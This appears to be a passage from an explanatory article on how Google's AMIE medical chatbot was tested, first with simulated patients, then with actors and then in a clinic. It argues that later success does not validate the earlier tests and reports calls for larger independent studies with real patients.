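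Even so, the clinic produced difficulties that simulated patients would not. Two people turned out to want help with something other than the complaint they had booked for, and the researchers had to exclude them because of the nature of that problem. Twelve more did not complete the chat because of technical problems, system failures or departures from the study's rules.

### Why later success does not validate earlier tests

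AMIE did well with actors after training with simulated patients, and then did reasonably well with real patients. The system, the cases and the comparison all changed between stages, so these results don't prove that each stage predicted the next.

| Stage | Version of AMIE | Patients | Cases | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Built on PaLM 2, with medical training | Simulated | Generated vignettes | – |
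| OSCE | The same | Actors | 159 written scenarios | 20 primary care doctors |
| Clinic | Built on Gemini 2.5, without medical training | Real | The patients' own complaints | The patients' doctors |

The version of AMIE used in the clinic was largely a new system. Brodeur and colleagues started from a general-purpose model and refined its instructions with feedback from clinicians and conversations with simulated patients. Halfway through the study, they switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies were taking too long. A high score for the earlier AMIE with actors is therefore not a prediction of how the clinic version would perform with patients.

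Even if the system had stayed the same, one success couldn't show that a test is informative. Suppose Google had ten chatbots that would all do well in a clinic and chose one by tossing coins. The chosen chatbot would succeed, even though the coin tosses had nothing to do with how well it performed. To find out whether simulated patients predict performance, researchers also need to know how systems that score badly with them perform with people. If those systems do just as well with actors as the high-scoring ones, the simulated scores are useless for choosing between systems. Developers rarely find this out, because they only move their best systems on to further testing.

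A failure in the clinic would not have shown that the simulated patients were at fault, because the actors could have been unrepresentative or the clinic's patients could have had harder illnesses. Only a comparison on the same cases would separate these explanations. Tu and colleagues' main results compare AMIE with doctors, so they don't show whether simulated patients would have given AMIE the same score as actors did.

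Google has extended AMIE's abilities faster than it has tested them on patients. Nature Asia's *Medical AI models for patient management* (2026) reports that AMIE performed at least as well as physicians in a study of disease management. *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities* (Palepu, 2026) presents a version that holds video consultations in simulated settings. The clinic study used text chat before a single appointment, so it provides no evidence about video and very little about managing an illness over several visits.

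### Calls for tests with people

Bean and colleagues ask developers, policymakers and regulators to consider basing their judgments of how chatbots interact on tests with human users, before anyone deploys the chatbots in healthcare. Their results support this for chatbots that advise the public directly. Simulated patients may still be useful earlier on, when a developer wants to find faults cheaply.

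Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the Royal College of General Practitioners, Britain's professional body for family doctors, told Hits Radio that the small clinic study of AMIE was welcome because so much earlier evidence came from simulated cases. She, too, wanted larger, independent studies comparing such tools with current care, along with appropriate regulation and clear accountability, before the health service adopts them. She noted that a doctor had supervised every conversation and spoken to the patient afterwards, so the study can't show how safe AMIE would be without a doctor's involvement.
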